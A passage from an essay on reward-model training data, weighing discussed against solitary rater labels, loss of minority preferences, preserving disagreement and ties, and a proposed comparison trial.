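A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which it did not produce one. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good language models. Mismatches between the reward model and the language model's training did more harm, such as a different base model or different kinds of prompts. A few points of extra label accuracy could therefore make no difference to the final language model.

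Discussion also leaves the developer with fewer labels. The 10,200 rater-minutes in the budget above would be enough for three solitary ratings on each of 3,400 items instead of 1,000. Unless the raters share a bias, the larger set may well produce a better model, because it covers more kinds of prompts.

Krause and colleagues used both kinds of label. They trained their system on more than 1.6 million cheaply graded images and chose its settings using 3,737 images that specialists had discussed. Discussed grades also made progress easier to measure. When the researchers increased the resolution of the images, the system barely improved when measured against the specialists' majority vote. Measured against the consensus they reached through discussion, it improved from 0.952 to 0.984 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The researchers also changed several other parts of the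 system, so nobody can tell how much of its overall improvement came from the discussed images.

Discussion can also erase minority views. Suppose 60% of raters prefer detailed answers and 40% prefer brief ones. In the choice model, that split corresponds to a difference in quality of 0.41. If discussion persuades most of the minority to go along, and 95% of the final labels favour detail, the difference becomes 2.94. The reward model then represents a modest majority preference as a large gap in quality, and gives the language model much less reward for brief answers.

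Some developers may do better by keeping the disagreement in the data. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), a model that predicted each rater's label separately and then took a majority vote did better than one trained on majority labels. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about raters' backgrounds to remove careless labels while preserving consistent differences between groups. Models trained on the result significantly outperformed models trained on conventionally combined labels.

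Recording ties can also matter. Mushkani compared images from a model before and after training on residents' preferences. In 2,100 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's image 33.3% of the time and the original's 14.3%, and had no preference in the other 52.4%. Without the ties, the trained model would appear to win 70% of the time, and readers wouldn't know how often people had no preference.

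The trial described above should therefore end by training models. Starting from the same model each time, the developer would train one on the solitary labels, a second on the labels revised after discussion, and a third on a larger set of solitary labels that cost as much as the revised ones. The reference panel would compare their answers without knowing which model produced them. The developer would also count how often each model sounds certain when the evidence is inconclusive, because the panel could prefer a model's answers on average even if that model had learnt the bias.
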